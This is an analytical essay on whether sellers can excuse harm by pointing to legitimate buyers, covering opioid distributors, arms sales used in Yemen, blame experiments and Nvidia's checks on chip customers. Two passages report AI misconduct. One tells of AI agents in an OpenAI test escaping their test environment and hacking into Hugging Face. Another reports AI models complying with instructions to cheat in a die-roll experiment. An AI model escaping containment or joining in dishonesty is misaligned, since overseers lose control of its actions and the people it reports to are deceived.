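Kermit's residents cannot have taken 30 pills a day each. The pharmacy must have drawn customers from a much wider area, so the town's population is a misleading denominator. County figures are fairer, and Mingo County still received more than seven times the national average. According to the Sun Journal, a family-owned pharmacy in Albany, Kentucky, bought more pills per county resident between 2006 and 2012 than any other pharmacy in the United States. It bought 96 a year for each county resident, far less than Kermit's 11,000 for each town resident.

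A distributor could have made a better comparison by comparing pharmacies with one another. The DEA's analysis found that some West Virginia pharmacies received up to six times as much hydrocodone as an average rural pharmacy in the state. A similar benchmark helped convict Direct Sales, the morphine wholesaler.

The committee began investigating after newspapers reported huge shipments to small towns, and it studied five distributors in part of the state with the country's highest rate of overdose deaths. It warned that its findings might not apply to the distributors' conduct more broadly. The Kermit case therefore shows that a registered pharmacy could receive an extraordinary quantity of opioids, but not how common such pharmacies were.

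### The duty to stop suspicious orders

Federal regulations have long required distributors to do more than check that a pharmacy is registered. Distributors must run a system for spotting suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern, and must report them to the DEA. In 2007 the agency made clear that distributors must not simply ship these orders.

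A federal appeals court in Washington applied these rules in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), when it upheld the DEA's revocation of a distributor's registration. In a later opioid appeal, *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), Judge Keenan explained what *Masters* requires. After reporting a suspicious order, a distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate, and it may ship the order only if it can determine that the drugs are unlikely to reach illegal channels. DEA investigators can also combine the reports to find illegal activity that one company might miss.

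These duties apply to each order. A pharmacy with a valid registration and a clean record can still place a suspicious order, and the distributor then has to act on it. For opioids, American law had thus already required distributors to do more than check the buyer's standing.

The three largest distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, all vetted new pharmacies, visited existing ones and limited how many opioids each pharmacy could buy per month. Staff held and reviewed any order above the limit. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times the pharmacy's average monthly purchases over the previous four months.

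A limit based on a pharmacy's own past purchases can rise with the purchases it is meant to restrain. A hypothetical pharmacy that buys 10,000 pills a month would have a limit of 30,000. If it then bought 29,000 a month for four months, it would never trigger a review, and its limit would rise to 87,000. Cardinal instead set the limit at four times the average for pharmacies of similar size, so a pharmacy would have had more trouble raising its limit just by ordering more.

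All three companies also chose to raise limits, often when a pharmacy was about to exceed them. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were its "primary business", and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying them. Some McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic". Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them, about 2%, as suspicious. A limit exceeded that often does little to restrain a buyer, though some of the other orders may have had innocent explanations, since a pharmacy can gain customers when a competitor closes.

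Distributors could not easily deny that the DEA had warned them about diversion. From 2005, its officials met them individually and gave examples of their own customers whose orders suggested diversion. In 2006 and 2007 the agency sent every distributor three letters about its duties. In 2007 and 2008 it reached settlements with the three largest distributors over alleged violations, and two of the settlements included multimillion-dollar fines. Between 2005 and 2016, those three companies shipped more than 900 million doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone to West Virginia, a state of about 1.8 million people.

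The DEA shares the blame. It had the shipment database all along, but the committee found that it had not used the data effectively. It also saw the distributors' monitoring programs and did not object to their design, and it never prescribed a formula for the limits. With more than 1.73 million registrants to oversee, the agency depended on companies to police themselves and each other. A distributor that took a pharmacy's registration as proof of good conduct was therefore relying on an agency that relied on distributors to police pharmacies.

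### The Huntington case

In 2017 the city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County sued the three distributors. By then, more than one in ten of the area's residents were or had been addicted to opioids. The plaintiffs said the companies had created a public nuisance, which in West Virginia law means an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. The city and county asked for money to pay for treatment and prevention.

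Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses in 2021 and ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He held that the state's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of prescription drugs, and that the distributors only had to avoid pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market. He found no evidence that they had supplied any such pharmacies. He saw "nothing unreasonable about distributing controlled substances to fulfill legally written prescriptions" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2022). He treated overprescribing by doctors, dispensing by pharmacists and the diversion of pills to illegal use as intervening causes, much as Hart and Honoré might have treated a buyer's free choice.

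The plaintiffs appealed. The appeals court asked West Virginia's highest court whether nuisance law could apply to drug distribution, but that court declined to answer. In October 2025 the appeals court decided the question itself, holding that distributing opioids could be a public nuisance, and set aside Faber's judgment. It also rejected the companies' argument that they need only make sure they sell to "legitimate" pharmacies. Keenan wrote that distributors must examine individual orders because much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy is essentially part of the illegal market. The court returned the case to Faber to reconsider under the correct standard, without finding the companies liable.

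Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. He found that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" drove the volume of pills (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). He wrote that most doctors had acted in good faith under a standard of care that then favored treating pain more aggressively. Distributors received bulk orders and did not see individual prescriptions. The plaintiffs had argued in effect that the volume was unreasonable in itself, but Faber did not accept this. They had wanted the companies to scrutinize high-volume orders more closely (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). They plan to appeal.

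The ruling helps the distributors in court, but it undercuts the premise that harm comes from misuse. If Faber is right, much of the harm in Huntington began with ordinary use of a lawful drug, which licensed doctors prescribed in good faith and registered pharmacies dispensed. If the plaintiffs are right, registered pharmacies placed orders that a careful seller would have stopped. On either account, the buyers' good standing did not keep the public safe.

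Most communities never had a trial. The three distributors agreed to a $21 billion national settlement, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*. Huntington and Cabell County stayed out because they hoped to do better alone. Newsday reported that settlements across the opioid industry could exceed $50 billion and that the cases that have gone to trial show no clear trend. These settlements, like others, are weak evidence of fault.

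### Evidence in the distributors' favor

Nobody has counted the pharmacies and doctors who handled opioids without causing harm, but they were probably the great majority. Witnesses at the Huntington trial said that the top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of opioid doses in a given year. Prescribers in that group averaged at least 66 times as many doses as those outside it, so most licensed doctors prescribed rather little.

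Because of this concentration, the average buyer's good behavior is not very reassuring. Two Cabell County doctors, Deleno Webb and Philip Fisher, prescribed more than 24 million doses between them, Webb over two decades and Fisher over 15 years. Both eventually lost their licenses for excessive prescribing, but until then a seller who checked only their licenses would have found nothing wrong. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of frequent prescribers of "troublesome drugs" that included both men, and an expert testified that distributors had access to data that would have identified such outliers.

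AmerisourceBergen's lawyer answered that "high prescribing is not evidence of wrongdoing". That is correct, since a cancer specialist may prescribe far more opioids than a family doctor. But a high figure is a good reason to ask what kind of practice the doctor runs, and asking takes a distributor little effort.

Evidence is mixed on what happens when sellers tighten their checks. McKesson had revised its procedures by 2013, and afterwards it changed its customers' limits less often. Pill shipments fell by nearly 45% nationwide between 2011 and 2019. In Mingo County they fell to 21 pills per person. Distributors' checks can't account for the whole decline, because over the same years police closed corrupt clinics, the DEA moved hydrocodone products into a stricter legal class, and federal health officials advised doctors to prescribe less.

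One company's refusal often achieved little by itself. The House committee found that when a distributor stopped supplying a suspect pharmacy, others supplied it instead, and many of the suspect pharmacies in its report were still open in 2018. This supports the excuse that a competitor would fill the order. The excuse is less persuasive for the three largest companies, which together controlled most of the market and could have cut off much of the supply if they had all refused. Their share of pain pills rose from just under half in 2006–2014 to 83% in 2019 as other companies stopped shipping them.

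As the supply of pills shrank, people who were already addicted turned to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl, which is far more potent, and fatal overdoses rose to record levels. Cabell County came to have the country's highest death rate from those two drugs. Some patients in long-term pain also had trouble getting medicine they needed. Daniel Ciccarone, a drug researcher quoted by Rich and Ovalle, argued that the pills had created a large group of dependent people before the cutback began.

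If Ciccarone is right, distributors could have done far more good by acting on unusual orders early than by restricting supply after millions of people were addicted. The counties with the most pills per person before 2014 had the highest death rates afterwards, which fits this account. But this pattern can't prove it, because those counties may have shared other problems, such as poverty and injuries from heavy work, that would have raised deaths anyway.

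### Arms in Yemen

Arms makers supply far fewer customers than drug distributors, and no public database records what each customer does with its weapons. The war in Yemen is the best-documented recent case of recognized governments using weapons from licensed suppliers. The Royal Saudi Air Force began operating there in March 2015 with a fleet of mainly American and British aircraft. According to Amnesty International, aircraft from the Saudi-led coalition repeatedly struck homes, schools, hospitals and markets.

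A UN panel of experts examined a sample of nine airstrikes in which the coalition used guidance kits made in the United States and Britain. The strikes killed 84 civilians. The sample shows that precise weapons used by recognized governments can kill civilians, but not how often they do. To estimate a rate, investigators would need to examine a random sample of the thousands of strikes the coalition carried out, including those that hit only military targets.

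The death toll alone doesn't show whether there was misuse. Under the laws of war, an attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills some civilians, provided the attacker takes precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Deaths in such an attack are harm from ordinary use, because guidance kits are made to steer bombs to targets. If the pilots aimed at civilians, or their commanders ignored obvious dangers, the attack was misuse. A manufacturer can rarely tell the difference from the wreckage, although a pattern of strikes on hospitals and markets is strong evidence of misuse.

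Governments with much better access did not know how the goods were used either. Between 2015 and 2021 the US Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, that Baydas cites. That figure is the total support, not the amount that contributed to harm. The GAO concluded that the State and Defense departments needed better information on how this support affected civilians. This finding weakens the argument that companies can leave end use to the government, because the argument assumes officials have information that they had not gathered.

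Baydas explains that two American statutes prohibit arms transfers to countries engaged in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, yet successive administrations authorized sales to buyers that could fall into that group.

In 2007 Britain agreed to supply Saudi Arabia with 72 Typhoon fighters. The £4.43 billion deal, led by BAE, included training and spare parts over 11 years. Even a thorough check at the time could not have revealed how the Saudi air force would fight in Yemen eight years later. But the deal had about three years left when the air campaign began, so the supplier had time to reconsider its support in light of how the jets were being used.

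Some evidence on arms favors the defense. Amnesty, a severe critic of the industry, accepts that much of what arms companies export may pose no significant human rights risk. Many armies train with their weapons for decades and rarely fire them at anyone. Amnesty also chose its other examples for the harm they show. They include the Arquus vehicles in Egypt (the company exported more than 200) and Serbian guns that appeared in unlawful executions in Cameroon. Neither example shows how many similar exports caused no harm.

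### End-use checks and weapon tracing

American officials follow up on some exported weapons through the State Department's Blue Lantern program, for commercial sales, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry program, for sales the US government arranges. Both are designed mainly to confirm that the approved buyer has the weapons and is keeping them secure, so a check would not count it as a failure if an air force stored a bomb correctly and then dropped it on a wedding.

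Officials choose many Blue Lantern cases because something about the sale looks risky, so the failure rate among checked sales is probably higher than the rate among all exports. Even a low failure rate would not prove that buyers use the goods properly, since the checks mostly concern possession.

Field researchers record the serial numbers of weapons recovered from armed groups and try to trace each one back to its last lawful owner. A trace can prove that an approved buyer lost or passed on a particular weapon. But the researchers count only diverted weapons, not the much larger number that stayed in government armories. To calculate a rate of diversion, they would need to know how many weapons of the same kind the buyer received, and many governments keep that secret.

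### Which harms a check of standing could catch

Checking a buyer's license or registration works best at keeping goods from buyers who should never have had them. Faber found that the Huntington distributors had not supplied unregistered pharmacies, so the registration system kept some obviously unsuitable buyers out of their direct sales. This benefit is easy to overlook because prevented sales leave no victims to sue.

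The check is much weaker against diversion that an approved buyer carries out or allows. A registered pharmacy that supplies dealers has the same certificate as an honest one, but its orders are likely to look different, so the law requires distributors to watch the size and frequency of orders. The equivalent for weapons is checking stocks after delivery. Both methods rely on what the buyer does with the goods rather than on its reputation.

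Misuse by the approved buyer is harder to predict, but a record of earlier misuse helps. It was public knowledge that the coalition had bombed hospitals, and a few questions about Webb's and Fisher's prescriptions might have raised doubts years before they lost their licenses. Sellers could catch some misuse by considering such conduct when they judge whether a buyer is legitimate, which would be a much broader test than the license and ownership checks most of them rely on.

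Neither approach would have done much about doctors who prescribed opioids in good faith, with the right licenses and in line with the medical advice of their time. To reduce the harm from their prescriptions, a distributor would have had to notice that addiction was rising along with lawful sales and then limit its total shipments, at the risk of depriving patients who needed the drugs. A distributor is poorly placed to make that medical judgment alone, but it could have told regulators early and plainly what its sales figures showed.

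## Experiments on blame when harm passes through someone else

The opioid distributors argued that licensed doctors and pharmacists stood between them and the patients. Psychologists and economists have measured how much such arguments sway ordinary people. They describe or stage a harm that one party causes directly, then add an intermediary and see whether people blame the first party less. People usually do, but how much less depends on what they know and whether they can compare the case with another.

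### Selling a drug instead of raising its price

In 2005 the drug maker Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the price. Merck continued to manufacture the drugs, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues based a scenario on this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), in which a company, X, sells a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version X raises the price to $9, and in the other it sells the drug to a smaller company, Y, which raises the price to $15. Participants rated how unethical X was on a scale from 1 to 10.

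The 79 people who saw only one version were more lenient when X sold the drug, rating it 5.05 on average, against 6.85 when it raised the price itself. Another 71 people compared both versions and on average judged selling to be worse, scoring it 0.94 on a scale from −5 (raising the price was worse) to 5 (selling was worse). The pattern was the same for a developer that sold toxic land without cleaning it (165 people) and a power company that sold a coal plant to a buyer that polluted more (69 people).

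In all three scenarios the sale led to the greater harm, which weakens the reversal as evidence against sellers. People who saw both versions may simply have noticed that $15 is more than $9. Paharia and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments in which the price always rose to $9. In one, 518 Kentucky residents each rated a single version, and in the other, 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four.

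| How the price rose to $9 | Rating of X, one version seen | Rating of X, all versions seen |
|---|---|---|
| X raised it | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| X sold the drug to Y, which raised it | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| X sold the drug to Y, knowing that Y would raise it | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| X hired Y to sell the drug at $9 under Y's name | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw all four versions rated a company that knew what its buyer would do almost the same as one that raised the price itself. They were lenient only when the company might not have known, which fits the notice version of the defense.

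People who saw a single version reacted much less to X's knowledge. It raised the rating by half a point, which could be due to chance, and people still judged X less harshly than if it had acted directly. Even when X controlled the price by contract, people were somewhat more lenient because Y was involved, which is closer to the absolute version.

### Punishing players who pass on the choice

Rating a fictional company costs nothing, so economists have used games in which participants can take real money from one another. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes an experiment with 64 participants. One player could either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who then divided the money. A fourth player could reduce the first player's earnings by any amount.

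When the first player kept all $10, the fourth player took away $5.22 on average. When the first player sold the right for $10, which left the buyer with nothing to share, the fourth player took away $4.30, about 18% less, even though the poorer player got nothing either way. The reduction mostly disappeared when the first player made $7 or less, and Coffman found no reliable reduction in a variant that involved taking money instead of sharing it.

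The buyer's later actions had little effect on how much the seller was punished. When the first player sold the right for $5, the average punishment was $0.78 if the buyer passed the other $5 to the poorer player and $1.27 if the buyer kept everything. Similarly, Coffman found that people rewarded charitable giving less when a go-between was more prominent.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let the victims punish both the person who delegated the decision and the person who made it. In the main version, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair division, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 point for each of the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two remaining players could then spend a point to remove up to seven points from others.

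A players who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment by the victims. When A left the choice to B and B chose the same division, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96, so about a quarter of the punishment fell on A. The pattern was stable over ten rounds played by 96 other students.

The intervening-agent argument excuses the first person only if the second acts freely, but people were also lenient when nobody else had made a free choice. Coffman's buyers had nothing left to decide if they paid the full $10. In another of Bartling and Fischbacher's versions, with 132 students, A could leave the decision to a die that had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. When the die produced it, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports that selfish players also escaped some punishment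 by handing the decision to someone who had no fair option, and that the victims punished that person more.

Some of this leniency is hard to justify. A die can't take responsibility, and a player who relies on one has still chosen to risk an unfair result. But it was reasonable to punish A somewhat less for using the die than for choosing the unfair division outright, because the die gave the victims a 60% chance of a fair one. That reason doesn't apply to the powerless intermediary, who gave the victims no chance of a fair division.

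### Using someone else to act selfishly

If an intermediary reduces blame, some people will use one for that reason. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, 17% of players who could delegate the decision to another player did so when nobody could punish them, and 56% did so when someone could. After punishment, those who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points (worth about $2.40 each), compared with 4.80 for those who chose fairly themselves and 4.73 for those who chose unfairly.

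Intermediaries can also leave victims worse off. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could get a selfish division without asking for one, by hiring an agent who was likely to make it. The parallel with a seller is loose, though, because an army doesn't buy weapons on the manufacturer's behalf.

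Consumers may behave similarly. Paharia and colleagues asked 743 people how likely they would be to hire a house cleaner for less than a living wage. Among people who saw only one offer, those asked to pay a cleaning firm $6.50 an hour were somewhat more willing than those asked to pay a cleaner $7 directly, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who saw both offers preferred to hire the cleaner directly.

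*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported. In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who gave a machine explicit rules, and to about 15% among those who only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. A second experiment, with 801 people, produced very similar figures.

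Another 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and AI models. They asked humans and models to cheat about equally often. When the instructions called for full cheating, three of the models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79% of the time. Human agents often refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. All four models are now old, and explicit prohibitions made them comply less.

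These experiments measured dishonesty rather than blame, and a seller rarely tells its customer what to do. The experiments still give the defense some support, because they suggest that an intermediary with scruples can prevent a wrong. A buyer that would refuse to misuse the goods is a safeguard, but the seller needs evidence that its buyer would refuse.

### When people blame someone further back

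*Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* (2026) reports four experiments, with 1,777 participants, in which people did blame someone earlier in the chain. They traced a series of connected actions back to its origin and blamed the person who had started it. This result may differ from the drug scenario because these actions spread from one person to the next. A company that sells a drug doesn't start a series of price rises that others join.

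In an oil-spill scenario from *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), people held the company that made the decision more responsible than the one that carried it out. This suggests that an intermediary does little to shield a supplier from blame if the supplier gives the orders. Most sellers of dangerous goods neither make the harmful decision nor carry it out, which partly explains why they attract less blame than their customers.

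Blame also depends on whether a person's choice could have changed the outcome. *Blame and praise* (2024) describes a game in which five people voted in turn on how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. The recipients mostly responded to how each person had voted and how decisive the vote was. People who think this way would probably blame a sole supplier more than one of many suppliers. This gives some psychological support to the excuse that a competitor would have filled the order.

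In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged harms involving an AI system, its user and its developer. They tended to see the developer as a strong cause of the harm, and when they did, they saw the user as less of a cause. An upstream company's role can therefore reduce the blame placed on the person closest to the harm, the reverse of what happened in the drug scenario.

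Paharia and colleagues suggest that people may think of blame as a fixed quantity to divide among those involved, so that each additional party reduces everyone else's share. But there is no good reason to think blame works like this; for example, two people who plan a robbery together are not each half as guilty as a lone robber.

### Whether the buyer's reputation matters

None of these experiments tested the legitimate-customer defense directly, because none compared a reputable buyer with a disreputable one. The buyer was a smaller company in the drug scenario and "lesser-known" in the land and coal scenarios. The intermediaries in the games were anonymous participants. People were still more lenient toward the seller, so the leniency can't have come from the buyer's good name. Some of the defense's appeal may likewise come from the presence of a buyer, legitimate or not.

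Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts when delegating to someone with a good reputation should reduce blame. It divides responsibility for a bad outcome according to how much each person's action raised its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that observers at first expect a 20% chance of an unfair division. A leaves the decision to B, who has a 60% chance of being unfair, which raises the probability by 40 percentage points. B then chooses unfairly, raising it by another 40 points, so A and B are equally responsible. If B had only a 20% chance of being unfair, A's choice would not have raised the probability, and A would bear no responsibility.

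On this measure, choosing a trustworthy buyer reduces the seller's responsibility only if the buyer's reputation is a good guide to how the buyer will behave. The measure predicted punishment in the games better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. However, it implied that A should be fully responsible for an unfair result from the die, and the victims were more forgiving than that.

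Marketing researchers have run experiments that varied the reputations of shops and brands, though the experiments concerned faulty products. Discount shops received a lot of blame when the product carried a prestigious brand, while upscale shops received more when the brand was weak. A company's share of the blame thus depended on its partner's reputation as well as its own, and a prestigious partner did not always reduce it.

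Researchers studying supply chains have mostly asked whether consumers blame a company for what its suppliers do. In four experiments reported in *Chain liability in multitier supply chains*, Hartmann and Benoit (2014) found that consumers do, and that they blame the company more when the environmental damage is more severe. Blame did not depend on how many steps separated the company from the supplier, or on whether an environmental management system was in place. But people may expect a company to control its suppliers more closely than its customers, so these results may not apply to sellers whose customers cause harm.

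Hoffmann, Yin and Hoffmann (2020), in *Chain of Blame*, studied consumers in several countries and found that when a supplier failed to meet its own stated standards, the reputation of the company it supplied suffered and people became more inclined to boycott that company. If the same is true of customers, a seller that advertises its buyers' good character may suffer more when one of them does harm.

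### From ratings to actual blame

People's judgments of blame do not show who deserves it. This is clearest in the drug scenario, where people gave contradictory judgments, rating the sale better or worse than a direct price rise depending on how the researchers presented it. Paharia and colleagues think the mistake is the leniency toward an indirect act judged on its own, since it persisted even when the company knew about the harm and controlled it. They acknowledge that comparing cases can also mislead people by drawing attention to whatever is easiest to compare.

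The stakes in these experiments were small, with Coffman's participants dividing $10 and some of Paharia's taking part for a candy bar. The leniency might shrink after a serious disaster, because Hartmann and Benoit found that people assign more blame when the damage is worse. But an intermediary's effect on conduct seems to persist when the stakes are higher. Paharia and colleagues cite a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants were even more willing to have a victim shocked when someone else would deliver the shocks.

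These findings may help explain why the legitimate-customer defense persuades people. The public usually hears about an approved sale without being asked to imagine the seller doing the same harm directly. Participants in a similar condition were the most lenient and reacted least to what the seller knew.

Paharia and colleagues also tested whether people become less lenient when they think about the seller's motives. They told 142 people about the drug company, and told some of them that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. People who considered this motive before rating the company judged its behavior more unethical (5.42) than those who considered it afterwards (4.40). A company that raised the price itself received 6.36.

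Critics could therefore make an indirect seller look worse just by suggesting that it secretly wants someone else to take the blame. That would often be unfair to arms makers, most of which sell to armies because making weapons is their business.

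## What chip makers and cloud providers say, check and can see

Compute suppliers have faced far fewer questions about their customers than arms makers have. That changed somewhat in September and October 2026, when two interviewers asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about labs that can't control what they build. His answers matter because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips.

### Huang's two interviews

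The New York Times published the first interview, with the journalist Ezra Klein, on September 23. Much of it concerned an accident at OpenAI. The lab was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang saw two engineering problems. In his view, testers need to isolate agents properly and tell them which ways of reaching their goal are off limits. Huang added that if labs say they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

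That strong statement applies only if the labs themselves say that containment is impossible, which a lab that wants to stay open is unlikely to do. Huang also did not make clear whether "we" meant governments, the industry or Nvidia.

Huang placed the responsibility on the labs. Companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, he said, and nobody is pushing them to release anything untested. Klein cited a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who wrote that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Huang rejected that argument but supported the letter's call for third-party safety auditors. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that he regards the labs' fears as a "distraction". Audits would matter to the legitimate-customer defense because a bad one would give Nvidia notice about a particular lab.

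In the second interview, Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026), adding that he would talk to the company first. He said Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies and "there's a limit to the judgment" it applies to how they use a general-purpose technology. He thought the current level of concern was unwarranted and attributed it to the growing pains of young companies.

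Three weeks after discussing the OpenAI breakout, Huang still treated cutting off a customer as hypothetical. He may be right that one accident doesn't justify it, since a supplier that cut off customers after their first failure would have few left and would give them a reason to hide their failures. But he didn't name any event that would justify it, so nobody outside Nvidia can tell whether a lab has come close to being cut off.

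Huang also has a financial interest in the answer. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, points out that Huang's remedy for unsafe AI is more AI, specifically monitoring and containment tools that Nvidia is building a team to sell. Nvidia would also sell more chips if AI were more widely adopted. It has pledged $250 million worth of computing time over five years to British research on AI safety.

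### What Nvidia has put in writing

Some of Nvidia's written commitments go further than Huang did. In its *Human Rights Policy* (2022), Nvidia promised not to pursue business it believed to be "illegal, unethical, or immoral". If it became aware of a concern that a business partner was using its products in human rights abuses, it would restrict or stop business until it had "high confidence" that this was not happening. A concern is a much lower threshold than proof. But Nvidia also wrote that it could not vet every future use of a programmable chip or monitor how customers used its chips, so it might seldom hear of a concern. Nvidia updated the policy in fiscal 2026 and may have changed these terms.

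Nvidia (2024) gave a narrower answer in a three-sentence reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks companies' human rights records. It described its products as general-purpose platforms "intended for socially beneficial purposes". It requires customers to obey US law, including export controls, and takes "appropriate action" if it discovers a customer violating its terms of use. Under this reply, Nvidia would have no reason to act against a lab that obeyed the law and the terms, however dangerous the lab's work was.

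Nvidia acknowledged the risk more openly in its human rights statement for the following period, in its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*. An internal assessment had identified "responsible product use" as one of five main areas of human rights risk. Nvidia thereby accepted that what customers do with its chips is partly its own concern. The statement describes two steps, designing products responsibly and giving customers tools to make their own products safer, neither of which involves finding out what a customer is doing.

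Nvidia seems to check its suppliers far more closely than its customers. In fiscal 2026 it reviewed outside audits of 45% of its strategic suppliers, which brought the total over two years to 93%. The audits cover forced labor, child labor and freedom of association. Nvidia gives no similar figure for customers, and in its summary of how it engages with different groups, it lists only answering customers' requests for sustainability data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) found that Nvidia had endorsed the UN Guiding Principles but listed extra checks for conflict areas only on minerals.

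These statements amount to the notice version of the defense. Nvidia doesn't take the absolute version, which would require claiming that a customer's good standing settles the matter whatever the company later learns. It also nowhere accepts a share of the blame for what customers do, as the mitigation version would require. It comes closest in a warning to investors in its annual report, which ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholders, quotes in a resolution about military sales. Nvidia cautioned that AI products with "unintended consequences" could damage its reputation or expose it to legal liability, but it can acknowledge that risk without believing it would be at fault.

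The 2024 reply comes close to the absolute version, though, since it ties Nvidia's duty to breaches of law and contract. Whether the notice version means more than that in practice depends on how Nvidia could learn of a lab's conduct.

### Nvidia's checks on its buyers

Nvidia checks its buyers much more thoroughly than it used to, mainly to stop chips from reaching China. Constantin (2026), *Nvidia builds a white list*, cites a Financial Times report from July that the company had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia and stepped up its inquiries in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers there did not make the list, though they could reapply after making changes. Nvidia tightened its checks after pressure from Washington and several cases of chips being diverted.

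In November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went further, with a rule meant to stop customers from getting around export limits by using chips over the internet, in data centers in other countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the two main requirements. A data center needs a license for its advanced chips if it provides significant compute to a company that has its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company based in the United States.

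The rule therefore depends on where a company is based. An American lab could get chips to train a hazardous model in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian hospital could get the same chips to read X-rays.

A week after the rule took effect, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) carried a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. On November 30, days before Huang was due to testify to Congress about smuggling, Nvidia announced a larger compliance program. It will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there,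 and will apply the remote access rule worldwide. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer and setting up a national security team to assess the risks of its products, services and customers (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*).

| Check | What Nvidia learns | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-buyer list | Whether a company seems likely to pass chips on | Buyers in parts of Asia |
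| Fleet Intelligence | Whether the chips are genuine and where they are | Neoclouds outside the United States |
| Visits after delivery | Whether the chips are still at the approved site | Customer sites |
| Remote access rule | Where the user and its parent company are based | Data centers worldwide |
| National security assessment | Whether a customer or product is a security risk | Customers in general |

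Only the national security assessment could plausibly cover what an approved lab trains. A model that can break into computer networks is a security risk whoever owns it, and a team with government experience would understand that. But Nvidia announced the team as part of a program on smuggling and export controls, so it will probably spend most of its time on customers' links to China. The other checks would give the same result whether a lab was training a harmless translation program or a model it didn't know how to control.

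Fleet Intelligence weakens Nvidia's old claim that it can't see its chips in the field. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the tool can map a customer's chips around the world, monitor their health and use cryptography to verify that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia does not say the tool reports what the chips are computing. The tool covers only a small part of what the company sells. It runs on just over 100,000 data center chips, while Nvidia describes in its sustainability report connecting hundreds of thousands to act as a single computer.

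Nvidia no longer relies on its customers' standing to prevent diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at one of its American partners, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia had passed background and know-your-customer checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Nvidia and the US government evidently concluded that someone had to keep checking buyers after the sale. They have not drawn the same conclusion about the danger from how approved buyers use the chips they keep. The halt in Southeast Asia also shows how much power Nvidia has, since it could reportedly stop deliveries to four countries by instructing its manufacturers.

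### What a cloud provider can see

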